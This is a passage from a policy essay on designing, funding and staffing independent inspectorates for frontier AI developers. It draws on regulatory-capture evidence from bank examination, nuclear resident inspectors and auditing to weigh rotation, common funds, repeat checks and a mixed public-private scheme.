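The leniency seems to have done harm, since states whose examiners were much more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when their agencies lacked money and skilled staff. They found no support for the revolving door as an explanation of the difference.

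The banks were mostly small, and only those graded 1 or 2 at their last examination were in the rotation. Still, the study is a warning for a state such as California, which gets jobs and a lot of tax revenue from AI companies. A federal agency would worry less about jobs in San Francisco, but could be just as reluctant to slow down companies it sees as national champions.

Alternation also has a use that the bank regulators did not intend. If two teams take turns at the same developer and one always finds less, their managers have a reason to ask why, which a single permanent team would not give them. But alternation was more lenient than the older arrangement, in which federal and state examiners both supervised the bank in every period. Some banks also appear to have tidied their accounts before the federal examiners arrived, so an AI regulator should not announce which team is coming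 next.

### Who pays

A contract with the developer is the quickest way to pay an assessor and the easiest for the developer to abuse. Koivula and Tlaie note that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. An AI assessor that also sold a developer help with its training runs would have a similar conflict of interest.

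An assessor that works unpaid, as METR does, still depends on donors and on the company's permission. METR has evaluated some released models, including Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developers' involvement. This is valuable, but it is impossible for a model that only the developer can run.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors, as the central fund in Gujarat did. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial money, and an independent non-profit would run the fund.

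This could start without a new law, but a company could then stop paying whenever it liked. Even fierce competitors may agree that they want gentle assessors, so the companies should have no power to appoint or remove the fund's trustees. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power. A charge on the total cost of computing would be fairer.

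A regulator can make the payments compulsory. US national banks and nuclear plants pay for most of their own regulation. GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) warns that a regulator funded this way may feel pressure to attract and keep banks, because a bank that switches regulators takes its fees with it. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision after its previous regulators became more critical of its lending. The office, which Congress later abolished, also got more than a tenth of its revenue from Washington Mutual, whose failure in 2008 was the largest of any bank in US history.

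An AI regulator funded by fees from five companies would get, on average, a fifth of its revenue from each. Developers should therefore not be able to choose their regulator, and the law should fix the regulator's total budget in advance. If one company stopped paying, the others or the Treasury would make up the difference, so the regulator would have no financial reason to keep that company happy.

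An inspectorate funded by general taxation doesn't depend on the companies for money, but it must compete with the rest of the government for its budget every year. Fees don't fully protect a regulator from politicians either. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects most of its budget from the industry, but Congress still sets the amount, and the agency has been losing staff despite the fees. Compulsory fees with a budget fixed for several years are probably the best of these arrangements, since neither one company nor one year's budget dispute could easily leave the inspectors short of money.

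### How long an inspector should stay

The NRC used to move its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years. According to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025), the commissioners raised the limit to ten because the agency was struggling to fill the posts. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, pointed out that the old rule made inspectors, who live near their plants, relocate at least every seven years. The commissioners also agreed to let inspectors telework full-time for up to three years after a tour so that fewer would have to move.

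The agency has worried about this for decades. NRC (1997) reported that residents had less experience on average than in the past and that more had left the programme in each of the previous four years. The commissioners had asked staff how to balance objectivity against continuity of expertise. The 2025 change moved that balance towards continuity for a practical reason, so it is not evidence that inspectors stay objective for ten years.

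Some bank regulators rotate examiners sooner. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) moves the lead examiner of a large bank to a different bank every five years. According to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, the Federal Reserve has a similar limit, but the GAO found in 2024 that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had no limit for the case managers who oversee large banks.

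There is little evidence that rotation prevents capture. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from filing false reports, because the next auditor also wanted the plant's business. The alternating bank examiners worked for different agencies, so their grades are weak evidence of what happens when an agency replaces one of its own examiners with another.

Short tours suit AI developers better than nuclear plants. An inspector's technical knowledge of a company will go out of date within a few years anyway, and several leading developers have their main offices in or near San Francisco, so an inspector could change companies without moving home. The main loss would be the inspector's knowledge of whom to ask and whose assurances to trust. A regulator could limit that loss by replacing a third of each team every year instead of the whole team every third year.

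The NRC has other practices worth copying. Residents must spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and a new resident normally overlaps with the old one for about three months (NRC, 2026). A week at a rival developer would let an AI inspector notice if something considered normal at the company they usually inspect is unusual elsewhere. The NRC also discourages residents from social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose earlier relationships (NRC, *Resident Inspector Program*, 2022). Most qualified recruits for AI inspection would have such relationships to disclose.

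### Moving examiners out of the banks

Another way to reduce daily contact is to move inspectors out of the company's offices. Thomas Curry, then head of the OCC, asked a team of international regulators to review the agency's work. According to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*, they advised moving examiners from the largest banks to a central office, especially examiners who had been on site for more than five years. They worried that people inside one bank might miss problems affecting many banks.

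The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency planned to move its examiners out of the banks they supervise but did not fully carry out the plan. In 2017 the agency's acting head, Keith Noreika, paused the move in New York, where office space is expensive, according to Financial Advisor's *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*. He was willing to withdraw examiners from banks in smaller cities such as Pittsburgh. Noreika, a former bank lawyer, did not accept that working on site leads to capture, and said he wanted supervision to remain effective.

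Studies of field office closures give him some support, since banks took more risks after their supervisors moved further away. But those closures often left supervisors a long drive from the bank, while the OCC's plan could have left examiners within a short walk.

AI inspectors could spend two or three days a week at the developer and the rest in an office shared with inspectors assigned to other developers. They would write their reports there, where colleagues with no ties to the company could question them. The rent would be small compared with the inspectors' salaries. Inspectors would hear less office gossip than full-time residents, but this is probably a smaller drawback than never discussing their findings with anyone outside the company.

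### Filling sixty posts

These rules depend heavily on how many experts the regulator can recruit. Suppose five frontier developers have 12 inspectors each, or 60 in total. If each tour lasts three years, 20 inspectors leave their posts every year. If half of them move to posts at another developer and half quit the service, the regulator must recruit 10 new experts a year.

| Length of tour | Changes of post a year | New recruits a year | Staff time spent on three-month handovers |
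|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30 | 15 | 7.5 full-time posts |
| 3 years | 20 | 10 | 5 full-time posts |
| 5 years | 12 | 6 | 3 full-time posts |
| 10 years | 6 | 3 | 1.5 full-time posts |

The table simplifies by assuming that half of those leaving a post always quit. Some people who would have left after three years will also leave early from a five-year tour. Losing 10 of 60 inspectors a year is 17% turnover. The NRC expected 10.8% of its staff to leave in fiscal year 2025, more than in previous years. At the NRC's rate, the AI service would need six or seven recruits a year.

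The new service would need to hire 60 people to open and then ten more each year. METR, probably the best-known assessor, had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, so the service would be hiring the equivalent of a fifth of METR every year. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, which shows that a government can assemble a group of that size, though for a different job.

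Slow hiring would make the shortage worse. A review described in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* found that the NRC takes nearly twice the federal target time to fill a post. If an AI regulator took six months to replace each person who quit, five of its 60 posts would be empty on average. The regulator should therefore start recruiting before inspectors finish their tours, and it should train some people who know computer security or nuclear inspection but have never worked at an AI developer.

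### Safeguards that work against each other

A long cooling-off period protects against favours for a future employer, but it also takes experts out of the field. If 10 inspectors quit each year, a three-year ban on working anywhere in the industry would keep 30 people away from frontier developers at any time, half as many as the service employs. A one-year ban covering only the company they inspected would leave them free to work elsewhere in the industry. The regulator could encourage former inspectors to spend that year at a university or a non-profit assessor, where they could train their successors.

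Someone also has to check that such rules work. According to regreport.info's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’ related to documentation of bank examiners’ findings* (2020), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had no process for collecting information about departing examiners' next jobs, so it struggled to tell whose old working papers to review for bias. An outside auditor can point out such gaps but can't always get them fixed. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a study of the OCC, made nine recommendations on capture and related matters. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on the other three.

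Having several agencies makes it harder for a company to win over all its inspectors, but easier for each agency to leave a problem to another. Agarwal and colleagues recount that a congressional investigation blamed Washington Mutual's failure largely on late action by two regulators that supervised it inconsistently. An AI law should make one agency responsible for each decision and give a second agency the right to re-examine a sample of its work. The second agency could publish any disagreement, but the first would still have to decide by a fixed date.

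Employees and managers may say less to inspectors if they expect to read it in a published report. One compromise is to publish the findings but keep interview notes confidential. The second agency would read a sample of the notes and announce whether the findings reflect them fairly. This applies the method of Gujarat's repeat readings to the report itself, and employees' names would never have to leave the inspectorate.

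### Which features deserve priority

| Feature | Steps it mainly protects | Quality of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer chooses the inspector | Report | Good: part of a successful randomised experiment, but never tested alone | Developers lose control over whom they admit |
| A common fund or regulator pays | Report | Good, with the same limit | A dispute over how to share the bill |
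| A second team repeats a random sample of checks | Recognise, report | Good for measurable facts; untested for judgements about AI | Up to 12 extra experts for a 20% sample of the work of 60 |
| Compulsory fees and a multi-year budget | All four, by keeping posts filled | Long practice in other industries, but no experiment | About $10 million a year per developer in the staffing example |
| Rotation of individual inspectors | Recognise, report | Weak | Lost knowledge and time spent on handovers |
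| A second agency | Report, act | Moderate: a strong study shows that agencies differ, but not which arrangement is best | Duplicated work and unclear responsibility |
| A shared office away from the company | Recognise, report | Weak, and studies of closed bank offices point the other way | Less informal contact |
| A cooling-off period | Report | Mixed | Fewer recruits |
| Published findings | Report, act | Little direct evidence on inspectors | Less candour |

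The fee estimate is based on a salary of $400,000 and another $400,000 in overheads for each of 60 inspectors, or $48 million a year in total. That is near the bottom of the range that Koivula and Tlaie suggest for each company's contribution. The estimate for repeat checks may be too high, because it assumes that checking a piece of work takes as long as doing it the first time.

Governments should first stop developers from appointing and paying their own inspectors, because those changes have the best evidence behind them and need few additional experts. Repeat checks should come next. Rotation is worth including mainly because staggered three-year tours are fairly cheap in AI, but governments should not rely on it alone, since it was one of the safeguards that failed in Gujarat.

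### Public, private or mixed

The law could give a wholly public inspectorate the right to enter a company, demand records and stay against the company's wishes. But the inspectorate would have to recruit all 60 experts itself, at public salaries unless the law allowed more, and politicians could cut its budget or redirect its work.

Private assessors can start sooner and pay more freely, and some already have the skills. An independent fund could solve much of the problem of who chooses them, but it could not force a developer to open a file or delay a model, and it would have little to offer a developer that refused to join. A licensing law would help with the quality of assessors. The United States has overseen the auditors of listed companies since 2002 through a body that registers, investigates and fines them, but the companies still choose and pay their auditors.

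In a mixed scheme, a permanent government core would decide what to examine, use the legal powers and sign the reports. It would assign private specialists to join it for months at a time, and fees on the industry would pay for them. Suppose the core had 25 people, five at each developer, and specialists filled the other 35 places. With five-year tours, five core posts would change hands each year. If half of the people finishing their tours quit, the government would need to recruit five new experts every two years, compared with 12 for a wholly public service with tours of the same length.

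A mixed scheme would still need the 35 specialists. It doesn't create more experts, but it lets people contribute without leaving their employer, and one person can serve at several developers in turn. No single organisation could supply so many, so the government would probably have to begin with fewer places and pay assessors to train more staff.

A mixed scheme could also repeat the FAA's mistake on the 737 MAX if its core inspectors only managed contracts. Core inspectors should therefore do some of the technical work and repeat a share of the specialists' checks themselves. The specialists' employers should also have to give up paid work for any developer their staff are inspecting.

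The mixed scheme is the best choice for at least the first five years. It can put inspectors with legal backing in place sooner than a wholly public service could, and it keeps the developer from choosing its own inspectors. If the core grows skilled enough, the government can gradually fill more of the posts itself.

California could try something similar first, because Newsom's expert panel has already asked the state to consider assigning verifiers to companies. Developers could also voluntarily let an independent body choose their next assessors. There is perhaps a one-in-five chance that any of them will do so by the end of 2027, because choosing its own assessor is among the most useful forms of control a company has.
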